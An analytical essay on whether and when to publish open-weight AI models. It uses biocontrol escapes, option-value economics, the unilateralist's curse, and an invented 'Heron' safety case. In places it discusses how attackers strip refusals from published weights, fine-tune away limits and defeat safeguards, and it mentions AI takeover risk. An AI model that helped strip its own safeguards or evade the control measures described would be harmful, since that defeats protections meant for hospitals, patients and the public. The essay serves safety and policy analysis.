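Gene drives have no field record, but biological control does. For more than a century, governments have imported insects and diseases that attack weeds and pests, and many of these agents have spread permanently. A 2014 review by Suckling and Sforza found that, of 512 weed-control agents released, more than 99% had no known significant harmful effect on other plants. The worst damage came from two insects, a cactus moth and a thistle weevil.

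Two in 512 is about 0.4%, but the true rate of such serious failures could be up to about 1.2%, at the 95% confidence level. It could be higher if scientists overlooked some damage, although Suckling and Sforza argue that scientists would probably have noticed the collapse of a native plant population.

The moth, *Cactoblastis cactorum*, had been very successful against prickly pear in Australia before people took it to the Caribbean in 1957. By 1989 it had reached Florida, where it attacked native cacti. The weevil fed on native North American thistles. Testing had suggested it might, but officials at the time cared little about native thistles, so better tests would not have been enough to prevent the harm. Suckling and Sforza say neither insect would get approval today.

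Organisms can also escape during testing, before anyone has approved their release. In 1995 Australian government scientists were testing rabbit calicivirus, which is lethal to rabbits, in pens on Wardang Island, off South Australia. They relied on quarantine and a stretch of sea to contain it. By October the virus had reached the mainland, probably carried by flying insects, and it killed millions of rabbits within weeks. Australia approved its deliberate release the following year. The virus infected only rabbits, so the harm was limited.

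In 1997, New Zealand refused to import the same virus. Within weeks, someone had smuggled it in and farmers were spreading it. Refusing to import a useful organism may only delay its arrival if a neighbouring country already has it.

### What carries over to open weights

Developers of open models could copy the strict order of gene drive tests, which leaves the property that makes a release permanent until last. Hosting a model before releasing its weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, is roughly equivalent to releasing mosquitoes without a drive. Worst-case fine-tuning on secure machines is closer to the cage experiments. Like the field trial of a non-driving strain, however, hosting does not test what matters most, in this case what strangers do with weights they can edit.

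Before running a cage experiment, biologists also publish the mathematical model that predicts its result. An AI developer could similarly state in advance how much it expects fine-tuning to raise an AI model's score on a test of dangerous capabilities. If the increase fell outside the predicted range, the developer would know it did not understand the AI model well enough to release it.

Self-limiting gene drives have no good counterpart in open-weight releases. Designers can make a modified gene fade because it has to pass from parent to offspring, but a file of weights can be copied directly and perfectly. A developer could build an expiry date into the software around the model, but users could delete it. The nearest substitutes are releasing a smaller model or leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data, which reduce what a copy can do but not how long it lasts or how far it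 spreads. A better version published later resembles a reversal drive that cannot spread, because it replaces the old one only where users choose to install it.

Developers of open models could in principle seek consent, as gene drive projects do, but it would be much harder to obtain. Target Malaria could ask the people living at its field sites. The people whom an open model might harm could live anywhere, so a developer would have to consult governments or other representatives, perhaps starting with the countries whose defences are weakest. Burkina Faso could end a project on its own territory, but a government that objected to an open model could not keep the weights out, just as New Zealand could not keep out the rabbit virus it had refused to approve.

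Risk assessors in biology also count the harm of doing nothing. Malaria killed 610,000 people in 2024, and a working gene drive could prevent many such deaths. An open-weight developer should likewise estimate what the public would lose if the model were offered only as a hosted service, and have someone else check the estimate. It should count only the benefits that require published weights, such as private use or outside research.

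As with buried waste, the largest difference from open-weight models is deliberate attack. Assessors ask how an organism will spread and evolve, but generally not how an enemy might use it. Pathways-to-harm analysis works because nothing in the ecosystem is trying to get around a step that researchers have ruled out. With an open-weight model, an attacker whose DNA order is stopped by screening can ask the model about other suppliers or methods, so a pathway that seemed closed may reopen.

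Selection tends to favour mutations that block a gene drive, so evolution after release is mostly reassuring. People who modify an open-weight model, however, often do so to remove its limits. An attacker can also plan and combine several changes, whereas selection can act only on mutations that have already arisen.

A biologist can define the organism being assessed fairly tightly, as one strain with known modifications and a predictable range of mutations, whereas the developer of an open model cannot define the model that tightly.

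## The value of waiting and the standard of proof for a step that cannot be undone

Repository engineers and gene-drive researchers both leave the permanent step until last, and the public goes without the benefit in the meantime. In the 1970s economists worked out when waiting is worth that loss. They found that even if a step taken today is expected to do more good than harm, waiting can still be the better choice.

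### Why a good bet can be worth postponing

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the choice between preserving land and developing it. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business in a 1994 book, arguing that a firm that can build a factory now or next year holds something like a financial option, which it uses up by building. Option value is what the firm gains by keeping the choice open until it knows more.

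Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, reduces the land problem to two periods. Development is permanent, and at the start of the second period the owner learns what each use of the land is worth. An owner who has waited can then choose the better use in every case, which on average is worth

E[max(preserve, develop)]

where E means the average over everything that might turn out to be true. An owner who ignores the chance to learn picks whichever use looks better on average, which is worth

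max(E[preserve], E[develop])

The second amount can never be more than the first, and is usually less. This is true even if the owner is not cautious by temperament. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, nevertheless calculated the second amount.

Now consider a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. The numbers are invented, and the units could be billions of dollars. Publishing brings the public a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 5% chance that the model has a hidden hazard that will cost 300. Publishing now is worth

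20 − 0.05 × 300 = 5

so it looks worthwhile. But suppose the developer can wait one period, run a test that always finds the hazard, and publish only if the model passes. It loses the first period's benefit and gets

0.95 × 10 = 9.5

Waiting is worth almost twice as much, because it avoids the one case in twenty that ends in a very large loss.

Economists use "option value" for two different amounts. A developer that waited and learned nothing would not publish, because one period of benefit doesn't cover the expected loss of 15, so waiting would be worth 0. Learning raises that value to 9.5, and Arrow and Fisher's measure is this increase. Dixit and Pindyck compare waiting with the best alternative, publishing now, which is worth 5, and get 9.5 − 5 = 4.5. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that the two measures apply to different questions,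 although Fisher called them formally equivalent. For a developer who has not yet decided whether to wait, 4.5 is the relevant figure.

Waiting has option value only if the developer can learn something and would act on it. If no test result would have stopped the release of GLM-5.3, for example, Z.ai's two-week delay had none.

### Imperfect tests and impatient rivals

No real test finds every hazard. If the test misses a real hazard with probability *m*, the developer sometimes publishes a dangerous model after waiting, and waiting is worth

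0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × m × (10 − 300) = 9.5 − 14.5m

This exceeds 5 only when *m* is below about 31%. OpenAI's researchers did not estimate such a probability for their tests of gpt-oss.

If tests miss more than 31% of hazards, publishing at once has the higher expected value. This seems perverse, but the developer learns too little from such poor tests to make up for the benefit lost by waiting. However, a developer whose tests miss a third of hazards also has little reason to trust its 5% estimate of the chance of a hazard. If the true chance were 7%, publishing now would be worth −1.

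A rival can reduce the value of waiting in the same way. Suppose another company will publish an equally capable model in the second period with probability *r*, whatever the developer's test finds. If the hazard is real, the public suffers the loss anyway, so waiting is worth 9.5 − 14.5r. Waiting would still be worthwhile with either a test that misses 20% of hazards or a rival with a 20% chance of publishing. Together they would let the hazard through 36% of the time, which is too often for waiting to be worthwhile.

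However, the rival argument assumes the rival's decision is fixed, but a developer that waits and finds a hazard can warn the rival. Every developer can also make this argument at the same time, as with the marginal-risk argument.

Hosting the model changes the calculation much more than a better test would. Suppose a hosted service gives the public 8 of the 10 units of benefit each period and prevents the harm. Hosting for both periods is then worth 16, compared with 5 for publishing now. Hosting for one period, running the test, and publishing if the model passes is worth 17.9 − 14.9m, where m is the share of hazards the test misses. That beats continued hosting only if m is below about 13%. Hosted services do not prevent all harm, so these figures overstate their value, but hosting also lets developers see how people use a model. CBS News notes that Anthropic could detect people using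 Claude in ways that might support biological weapons development partly because it runs the service itself.

Waiting can also reduce the loss. If defenders use the first period to halve it, to 150, waiting is worth 9.5 − 7m, and publishing at once is better only if the test misses more than 64% of hazards. Without any test, publishing in the second period would be worth only 2.5, so preparation alone doesn't justify waiting in this example.

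### A standard of proof from benefit and loss

The same numbers give a standard of proof, meaning how strong the evidence must be before a developer may take the step. If *p* is the chance that the hazard is real, *B* the total benefit and *L* the loss, publishing is better than never publishing when

p < B / L

In the example, that threshold is 20/300, or 6.7%, so a 5% risk passes. The threshold is lower when the developer could wait for a perfect test. Publishing now then makes sense only if *p* is below 10/290, or 3.4%, so a 5% risk fails.

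| Loss if the hazard is real | Publish rather than never publish | Publish now rather than wait for a perfect test |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | Below 1 in 15 | Below 1 in 29 |
| 3,000 | Below 1 in 150 | Below about 1 in 300 |
| 30,000 | Below 1 in 1,500 | Below about 1 in 3,000 |

When the loss grows a hundredfold, the evidence has to be about a hundred times stronger. The American "reasonable expectation" rule for buried waste tightens faster, since a release only ten times as large must be a hundred times less likely. The British defence standard would also be stricter than the formula, because it accepts a risk only if removing it would cost grossly more than the removal is worth. Not publishing the example model would cost 20 and remove an expected loss of 15. Since 20 is not grossly more than 15, the standard would not allow publication.

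*B* and *L* have to cover everyone, which a developer may find hard to do honestly because it collects much of the benefit while strangers bear most of the loss. If it counted only its own losses, it could approve almost any model for release.

Testing can clear a bar of 1 in 15 but probably not one of 1 in 1,500. Suppose a developer starts with a 5% chance of a hazard and can test the model without losing any of the benefit. If the model passes, the chance falls to

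0.05m / (0.05m + 0.95)

To bring this below 1 in 1,500, the test must miss no more than about 1.3% of hazards. By the reasoning that applied to sixty failed attacks, the developer would have to show this by running the test on about 235 models known to be dangerous and catching every one, but nobody has that many such models.

Running several tests helps less than it seems to because tests of language models share blind spots. None can include an attack that nobody has invented yet. Four tests that each miss 30% of hazards would together miss 0.8% if they were independent, which would be good enough. But if every available test misses the same 2% of hazards, the chance of a hazard never falls below about 1 in 950, however many tests the model passes.

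Physicists once met a much stricter standard through calculation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recount in *Superintelligence Strategy* that some Manhattan Project scientists feared the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million, which in the formula implies a loss more than 300,000 times the benefit. The scientists could not establish so low a risk by testing, so they calculated from known physics that the risk was below Compton's limit. Hendrycks and colleagues want a similar limit for the risk of losing control of advanced AI, but there is no comparable theory for calculating what a stranger could make a published model do.

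### One attempt at real numbers

Few people have estimated *B* and *L* for an actual kind of release. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a 2025 post, does so for models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. It estimates that publishing such models would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year on average than if only well-guarded hosted models had this ability. Most of those deaths come from an added chance of "somewhat more than 0.1% per year" of a pandemic like COVID-19, which the post says killed about 30 million people. A 0.1% chance would give only 30,000 deaths a year, so the rest has to come from a higher probability or from rarer and deadlier pandemics. The author calls the estimate quite uncertain.

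At $1 million to $10 million a life, the yearly loss is $100 billion to $1 trillion. To offset that, publishing the weights would have to raise economic output by roughly 0.1% to 1% more than if companies only hosted the same models. The author doubts that it would, and on these numbers alone the release fails the cost-benefit test.

The author still thinks a release would probably do more good than harm. Outside researchers can study published weights freely, and open models make the public more aware of what AI can do. Both might reduce the risk of an AI takeover, which the author puts at about 30%. The author also expects takeover and similar dangers to kill perhaps 20% of the world's 8 billion people, or 1.6 billion. A release would therefore offset 100,000 deaths if it reduced the larger risk by one part in 16,000.

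This makes the conclusion very fragile. Nobody can measure an effect as small as one part in 16,000, and its direction is also uncertain, since the author concedes that open models might speed up dangerous AI research too. One commenter objected that safety researchers had hardly used the largest open models of the time and worked mostly with small ones. If that is still true, publishing only small models would capture most of the research benefit at much less risk. The author replied that the benefit was quite uncertain but might grow.

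The author would oppose publishing more capable models, for instance once they can speed up AI research by about half or spread and sustain themselves without help. Even for less capable models, the author says a company that published one would be taking "a unilateral and aggressive action" unless an impartial body had made the decision.

### The unilateralist's curse

With open weights, any one of many companies can make the release decision for everyone else. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyzes situations in which several people, all wanting the common good, can each take a step that affects everybody. If each acts on their own imperfect estimate of the step's value, the most optimistic person decides. Someone is therefore too likely to take a harmful step, and the problem gets worse as the number of people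 grows.

In their model, each estimate is the true value plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, one person has a 15.9% chance of wrongly thinking it positive. With *N* people, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.841^N

| People who could act | Chance that someone takes the harmful step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |
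| 20 | 97% |

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian grazier, released a dozen or two rabbits, reportedly saying that a few "could do little harm". Many other people could have introduced rabbits but had not.

Someone who knows about the unilateralist's curse can correct for it without talking to the others. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, if steps are as likely to be good as bad, each of four people should act only when their estimate is above 1, instead of above 0. If the true value is −1, this lowers the chance that anyone acts from 50% to about 9%. A step with a true value of +1 still goes ahead about 94% of the time, because only one of the four estimates has to exceed the higher threshold.

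A developer has reason to ask why companies with similar models have not released the weights. If they looked at the same risks and held back, the developer's own estimate of those risks is probably too optimistic. The inference is weaker if they held back to protect their sales, and the developer may not know their reason.

The model fits AI companies imperfectly. Their errors are not independent, since they rely on many of the same benchmarks, and ten companies that make the same mistake behave more like one company, which weakens the unilateralist's curse. But Bostrom and colleagues also assume that nobody acts out of self-interest, while a company that gains customers or reputation from a release has a reason to overestimate its value.

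In the two-period example, waiting stopped being worthwhile once a rival had a 31% chance of publishing. Four rivals with a 10% chance each are enough to pass that threshold, since the chance that at least one of them publishes is 34%. A developer that corrects its own judgment doesn't change what the others do, so Bostrom and colleagues also suggest ways for a group to decide together. In 1974 American microbiologists stopped research on recombinant DNA until they could agree on safety rules, which they did at the Asilomar conference the following February.

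National laws would solve the problem only in part. If each country decides for itself, the country most optimistic about open weights will allow releases that everyone else has to live with. But if every government in a group had a veto, the most pessimistic one would decide, and useful models would stay unpublished.

### Objections to the curse

Bostrom and colleagues raise the main objection to a rule against acting alone. Much of what people now call progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed, and it is not clear that such a rule would have improved history. They answer that successful mavericks may be easier to remember, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that a push toward acting alone did them good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds its reply on their concession about history.

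In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the theory but thinks institutions often deal with the problem already. A researcher who finds a promising drug molecule with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because it will then go through years of trials meant to catch the danger. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, badly regulated fields and new technologies, and he gives future AI as an example of all three.

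His drug example also shows why open weights are a hard case. The researcher can safely be optimistic because other people can stop the drug later. A developer that publishes weights has no later trial to rely on, so its own judgment has to be as careful as the whole sequence of trials would be.

### A ban above a capability level

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose an international agreement not to publish the weights of models above certain capability levels, such as that of an expert virologist. Once such weights are public, they write, the capability is "irreversibly proliferated". They think this could be much worse than a rival superpower stealing the same weights, because terrorists are far more likely than states to use biological weapons. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang has since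 spoken for Meta about its own open releases.

Their general rule is that societies should widely spread technology that favours defenders, and restrict technology that favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They put biology in the restricted group because a virus can spread faster than anyone can develop a cure. They make the same argument about power and water systems, whose owners may leave software unpatched for years. They are less worried about browsers such as Chrome, because these get frequent updates.

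The proposal dismisses voluntary pauses in AI development because no one could verify them. It has a practical advantage over them that it does not emphasize, which is that publishing weights is a public act. A government would still have trouble with an anonymous leak or a country that refused to sign.

The threshold for a ban is harder to define. Hendrycks and colleagues report that by early 2025 some AI systems without safeguards had outscored experts on many virology tests. Open models have had well over a year to catch up, so a ban based on test scores might already cover some published models. But Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial found that strong models did not clearly help novices in the summer of 2025. A ban triggered by test scores would probably take effect too early, and one triggered by real harm would take effect too late.

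### Judging each model by its tests

Dario Amodei takes a different position in his July 2026 post for Anthropic, saying the company has never asked for a ban on open weights as a category and calling open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He opposes stopping American businesses from using Chinese open models, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the users he worries about.

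He wants mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He thinks the answers to whether open models add risk, and whether developers can reduce it, "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". The testing would have to be worldwide, including China, which he thinks is possible because China also has reasons to fear biological weapons. He is concerned partly because a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence takes years even in the best case.

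Amodei asks for a measurement of *p* but does not say how low it must be for a model to pass. If *L* is as large as he fears in biology, no test could show that *p* is low enough, and his position could in practice amount to a ban. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* hints at this when it notes that he endorses only open models without dangerous capabilities, while the industry expects open models to become dangerous at hacking within a year. Anthropic sells closed models and would gain from a ban, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

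Testing modified copies of an open model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, answers the objection some people raise that testing is pointless because criminals will use a modified copy. Tech Policy Press also rejects the objection, but on the weaker ground that people can strip the safeguards from closed models too.

### Openness by default

Supporters of openness argue that waiting can also do permanent damage. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the July letter from industry, warns that a few closed providers could become single points of failure, customers could be locked in to one supplier, and innovation could move overseas. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign.

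The OECD notes that a policy's benefits and costs can both be irreversible. In the two-period example, if delaying by one period did lasting damage worth more than 4.5, publishing now would be better even with a perfect test.

The lasting damage from delaying a release depends on the length of the delay. A developer that waits six months can still publish afterward, and most customers can still switch. Permanent restrictions could do much more harm, particularly if they covered every strong model. A ban limited to expert-level virology would do less harm, because companies could still use open models to compete in other fields.

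Astral Codex Ten makes a different argument against acting early, though its author is neutral and does not expect open weights to last. Governments dislike preparing for disasters but react quickly after small ones. Criminals will probably misuse open models for hacking first, the damage will be bearable, and restrictions will follow. Most past bioterrorists were incompetent, and the typical attack by a non-state group killed nobody. AI will probably make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so the author expects a small attack to come first and serve as a warning. The author wants to give openness a chance partly because without it people may depend on a few companies, as "corporate serfs" instead of "free yeomen".

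The author acknowledges the strongest counterargument, that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so fast, that a warning attack may not happen in time. If there is one attempt every two years on average, and one year separates mild from extreme help, the chance of no attempt in that year is e^−0.5, or about 61%. The author replies that AI will probably make attempts more frequent, and that hacking will get people's attention anyway.

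Like the restrictions NTIA kept in reserve, a ban imposed after the first disaster would not reach models already published. Learning from a small disaster works well if those models can cause only small ones. But if the attackers used only part of what a published model could do, the warning would come too late to withdraw that model.

### Where the positions differ

| Quantity | Ban above a capability level | Case-by-case tests | Openness by default |
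|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of serious harm | High enough above the threshold to decide in advance | Unknown until someone tests the model | Lower, because defenders get the models too |
| Size of the loss | Catastrophic, with defences too slow to help | Possibly catastrophic in biology | Likely to start small, in Astral Codex Ten's version |
| Benefit of published weights | Not weighed above the threshold | Real, especially for less capable models | Large: competition, control and security research |
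| Lasting cost of delay | Not weighed above the threshold | Not weighed against the risk | Large: dependence on a few companies |
| What other countries will do | Self-interest can bring them to an agreement | China might accept tests for biological risk | Restrictions would push innovation abroad |

Evidence could narrow some of these gaps. Researchers could help measure the benefit of open release by comparing what people achieve with open and hosted versions of the same model. They could also track how fast owners patch their software. Other countries' behaviour is harder to predict, but a government can propose an agreement to find out whether China would join.

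The size of the loss matters most, because it determines whether testing can ever be enough. Where the loss is moderate and repairable, as with much hacking, the acceptable risk may be around 1 in 15, and case-by-case testing is reasonable. For a pandemic the acceptable risk is far lower, and a ban on releasing models above some level of biology skill is easier to defend, since no amount of testing would show that a very capable model was safe enough. The most direct disagreement is over how the first serious attack would go. Hendrycks and colleagues would act before it happens, while Astral Codex Ten expects it to be small enough to learn from.

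## A safety case for an open release, written out claim by claim

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights could write out its reasoning as a full safety case. Two published templates show how, but both include steps that rely on the developer keeping control of the model. A safety case for an open release has to replace those steps or do without them.

### What the published templates rely on

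Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out an inability argument about cyberattacks. For conventional attacks, the developer tests the model on stand-in tasks, starting with the easiest ways it could help someone do harm. Nobody can list novel attacks in advance, so for those the template relies on monitoring, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency procedure for taking the model offline.

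Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, work through a version that allows one day to detect a novel attack, five to revise the case and one to take the model offline. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that this would not work for an open model, and say its safety case may need more foresight. Feakins and colleagues criticise this part of the template even for hosted models, because it goes from the evidence to the claim without an argument linking them.

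Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, argue instead that safeguards keep the expected harm from a hosted model below a threshold. They consider a novice attacker with less than $30,000, and the safeguards work by slowing that person down. If an attack takes 100 hours with an unrestricted model and getting past the filters takes another 60, some attackers will give up before they reach 160 hours. The developer keeps testing after launch and fixes problems within a month. In one simulation, someone finds a trick that defeats every safeguard, and the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, which leaves time for the fix.

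Once someone shares a copy of the published weights with the refusals removed, the extra 60 hours drop to almost zero. The safety case therefore has to show that the risk is low enough without any safeguards.

### An invented release

Heron is a hypothetical open-weight model that writes software, and all the numbers about it are invented. Training it cost $20 million in computing. Its developer wants to defend the claim that, over two years, publishing Heron's weights will add less than $50 million of expected damage from cyberattacks on hospitals and water companies.

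Five sub-claims support it.

| Sub-claim | What it states | Evidence the developer would offer |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | After $4.5 million of hostile fine-tuning, at release-day prices, Heron cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a junior security professional | Non-experts using the modified Heron solve 25% of a set of hacking challenges; junior professionals without it solve 40% |
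| Budget | For two years, no relevant attacker will do more to Heron than $4.5 million buys on release day | What people did to earlier open models, what past attackers spent, and a forecast of falling costs |
| Comparison | With existing tools, 2% of serious attacks succeed; Heron raises this to 3% | The same fine-tuning applied to the best open rivals, trials with human participants, and expert estimates |
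| Outside defences | Named suppliers and a national cyber agency stop half of the extra successes | Their records of how fast hospitals and water companies install fixes |
| Test limits | The known gaps in the tests do not hide enough ability to break the ceiling | A list of the gaps, an allowance for each, and a review by outside testers |

Suppose attackers make 400 serious attempts a year and each success does $10 million of damage. Heron then adds

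400 × $10 million × (3% − 2%) × ½ = $20 million a year

or $40 million over two years, which is under the limit. This is a simplified form of the calculation in the 2025 template by Clymer and colleagues, which also takes into account how long attackers persist.

Goemans and colleagues chose not to put a number on their top claim. They argue that nobody can yet evaluate such thresholds reliably, and that a number would suggest more rigour than the evidence supports. That is a fair objection to Heron's $40 million. But a number lets critics redo the calculation with different assumptions. With 600 attempts a year instead of 400, Heron would add $60 million and the top claim would fail.

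### Objections to the ceiling and the budget

Safety engineers test a claim by looking for its defeaters. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) separates defeaters that give a reason to believe a claim is false from those that only give a reason to doubt it, and both kinds apply to the claim about the ceiling.

Attackers may get more out of Heron than its developer did. Z.ai's further training more than doubled GLM-5.2's score on a test of building exploits. If attackers doubled the developer's result for Heron, non-experts would solve 50% of the challenges, above the 40% line. Goemans and colleagues add that a state may be able to train on private collections of software flaws that testers do not have. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that it is still unclear how to rigorously estimate the worst a model could do after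 realistic tampering.

Goemans and colleagues would respond by setting the threshold conservatively. Heron's developer has done that, since its result is 15 points below the threshold. But it cannot show that 15 points is enough, so it can only partly answer this defeater today.

The budget figure assumes that relevant attackers can spend $500,000 and that the cost of an attack falls threefold a year, so the tests had to cover nine times as much, or $4.5 million. A developer could exclude states from the relevant attackers on the grounds that they already have skilled hackers and would gain little from Heron. The claim's weakest point is that attackers can share their work. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* describes how published models lead to copies of copies, with the model in use moving further from the one the developer evaluated with each generation. If ten groups each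 spent $500,000, and each started from the previous group's published version, the final model would have had $5 million of work, which is more than Heron's developer tested, even though no group had exceeded the assumed budget.

The developer cannot answer this defeater before release. Afterwards it can watch public sites for modified versions, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes tools that infer which model a copy descends from. These tools cannot find private copies, and a determined person can get around them.

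### Objections to the comparison

A common objection to comparisons with rival models is that the baseline rises every time someone publishes a stronger one. The developer can answer this by fixing the baseline at a date well before Heron's release, and the ceiling also limits how far a series of small increases could go. The developer can also fine-tune the rival models as hard as it fine-tuned Heron, which Wallace and colleagues lacked the capacity to do when they compared gpt-oss with its rivals.

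The figures of 2% and 3% are much harder to defend. Test scores do not translate directly into the share of real attacks that succeed, so the developer would need a trial with people. By the usual statistical standard, the trial would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 3%. The largest comparable laboratory trial in biology had 153 people in total. Goemans and colleagues also warn that paid volunteers may not try as hard as real attackers or face the same practical obstacles.

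A developer could probably show that Heron is no more useful to attackers than two or three named rivals. But the top claim depends on the difference in successful attacks being one percentage point, which the developer could not show.

### Objections to the outside defences and the tests

Safeguards take up attackers' time, whereas the 2025 template treats outside defences, such as patching, as lowering either the chance that an attack succeeds or the damage if it does. For Heron, these defences halve the number of extra successful attacks. The developer would also have to show that they meet the usual conditions, such as having an owner and someone to maintain them.

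Patching records could support this claim for the hospitals and water companies that the named suppliers serve. However, anyone can download Heron, and an attacker can choose a hospital that none of those suppliers serves. The developer could narrow the top claim to the organisations it has records for. The narrower claim would be easier to defend but would not justify a worldwide release. If the defences stopped nothing, Heron would add $80 million over two years.

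The claim about test limits covers the gaps that the developer knows about. Its strongest defeater is a kind of attack that nobody has thought of, and so nobody has tested for. Goemans and colleagues handle this problem by taking the model offline. Barrett and colleagues point out that even for a hosted model, nobody can be sure that monitoring will catch something unknown. They suggest relying more on society's ability to absorb and recover from harm. Heron's safety case would then depend more on the outside defences, which are already hard to support.

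The developer cannot answer this defeater today. It can say that no earlier release led to a novel kind of attack, if that is still true, but the record is short and those models were weaker.

### How doubt adds up

Suppose the developer is 95% confident in each of the five sub-claims, which is generous given these objections. The top claim needs all five. If the five doubts never overlap, the chance that at least one sub-claim is false is 5 × 5%, or 25%, so the developer can be at least 75% confident in all five together. If the doubts are independent, the figure is

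0.95^5 ≈ 77%

and if they overlap completely, it is 95%. Barrett and colleagues list independence among the assumptions behind both the 75% and the 77% methods, but the 75% figure does not need it. Heron's doubts probably overlap a good deal, since the ceiling, the comparison and the test limits all depend on the same hacking challenges. This makes it more likely that all five are true, but it also means that one flaw in the challenges could undermine three claims at once.

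To be 95% confident in all five, the developer would need about 99% confidence in each. Barrett and colleagues did the same calculation for a small part of the Goemans template with seven components, and found that each would need about 99.3% confidence. They doubted that anyone could reach such levels for claims about uncertain future events.

Confidence in an argument is different from the risk stated in its conclusion. Barrett and colleagues compare it to a weather forecaster who predicts a sunny day and is right 95% of the time. For Heron, though, the two are connected, because the top claim is about expected damage and the chance that the argument is wrong is part of what to expect. Suppose that when the argument fails, Heron raises the success rate of attacks by five percentage points, instead of half a point. The damage would then be $400 million over two years. With 77% confidence,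 the expected damage is

0.77 × $40 million + 0.23 × $400 million ≈ $123 million

which is more than twice the limit. The developer's own doubts therefore contradict its top claim. To stay below $50 million, it would need to be more than 97% confident in the whole argument, or about 99.4% confident in each sub-claim.

It could try to avoid this by changing the structure. Barrett and colleagues note that confidence can rise when different arguments support the same claim. Suppose the developer said that it needs the outside defences plus either the comparison or the three claims about the model's abilities (ceiling, budget and test limits). The result would be

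0.95 × (1 − 0.05 × (1 − 0.95^3)) ≈ 94%

if the doubts were independent. But the comparison can't stand alone, because it sets no absolute limit on risk, and it depends on the same challenges as the ceiling.

A developer can also raise the result of these calculations by leaving out a claim. If Heron's developer omitted the claim about test limits, the product would rise from 77% to 81%, although the argument would be worse. Counting defeaters avoids this problem. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a method that records the number of resolved defeaters alongside the total. Heron's developer has faced six defeaters and fully answered only the one about the moving baseline, so its score would be one out of six. The method does not measure how serious each defeater is.

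*Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for stricter safety cases, makes defeaters and the developer's responses to them part of the case. As Barrett and colleagues apply the method, a claim counts as unsupported until the developer has refuted each defeater or openly accepted it as a remaining risk. On that basis, Heron's top claim is unsupported whether the calculation gives 77% or 94%, unless the developer accepts the other five risks. Those risks would fall mostly on hospital patients and households, who have no part in that decision.

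The developer's own staff are also poorly placed to judge how confident to be in the safety case, because they are trying to make it succeed. Barrett and colleagues recommend appointing challengers to find flaws, first inside the company and then outside it. They cite a missile defence system whose outside reviewers discovered that it could launch by accident. Challengers can keep testing a hosted model after launch, but Heron's challengers would need the weights, and enough time to attack them, before anyone else gets them. If nothing they found could stop the release, the safety case would be what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", a document that approves a decision already made.

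### When the claim expires

In their 2025 template, Clymer and colleagues describe a safety case as an ongoing process and expect the developer to keep refining the model's safeguards as threats change. Heron's developer can update its safety case but not the released model, so it needs to say how long the safety case applies.

The sub-claims expire at different times. The budget claim holds for two years if attack costs fall threefold a year, as the developer assumed, but for about 16 months if they fall fivefold. The outside defences may have an end date too, for example if a supplier has promised fixes for only 18 months. The whole case should expire as soon as any sub-claim does.

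The developer should not be free to make the total smaller by choosing a short period. Heron adds $20 million in damage a year, so a claim covering three years would come to $60 million and fail. The total would also reach $60 million if the yearly damage halved every year after the second, because the later years would add $10 million, $5 million, $2.5 million and so on, which comes to $20 million. A two-year claim is honest only if the developer also estimates the damage after those two years. The developer might have a good argument that the later damage will be small, since stronger open models may make Heron irrelevant to attackers, but those models may be dangerous themselves.

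On the expiry date, the developer should announce that it no longer claims Heron is safe enough and explain which sub-claim lapsed. Hospitals, insurers, regulators and companies that host Heron would then know to make their own assessments. The developer could also repeat the tests with current methods and, if the results supported it, make a new claim for another period. The tests might instead show that the old claim should have ended earlier.

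### What a review can still do

The developer should recheck the safety case before its expiry date. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* suggests indirect ways to learn how people use an open model, such as tracking misuse of similar hosted models, modified copies on public sites, and incident reports shared between companies. These signals will miss a careful attacker, but some would show that a sub-claim has failed.

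| What the review finds | Sub-claim affected | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| With a public modified copy, non-experts solve 45% of the challenges | Ceiling | Tell the cyber agency which skills improved, ask hosting sites to remove the copy, and hold back the next model |
| Attack costs are falling fivefold a year | Budget | Bring the expiry date forward to 16 months |
| A supplier stops issuing fixes | Outside defences | Warn its customers, and pay for someone else to maintain the software |
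| Criminals use a new kind of attack | Test limits | Share examples with defenders, and add the attack to the tests for later models |

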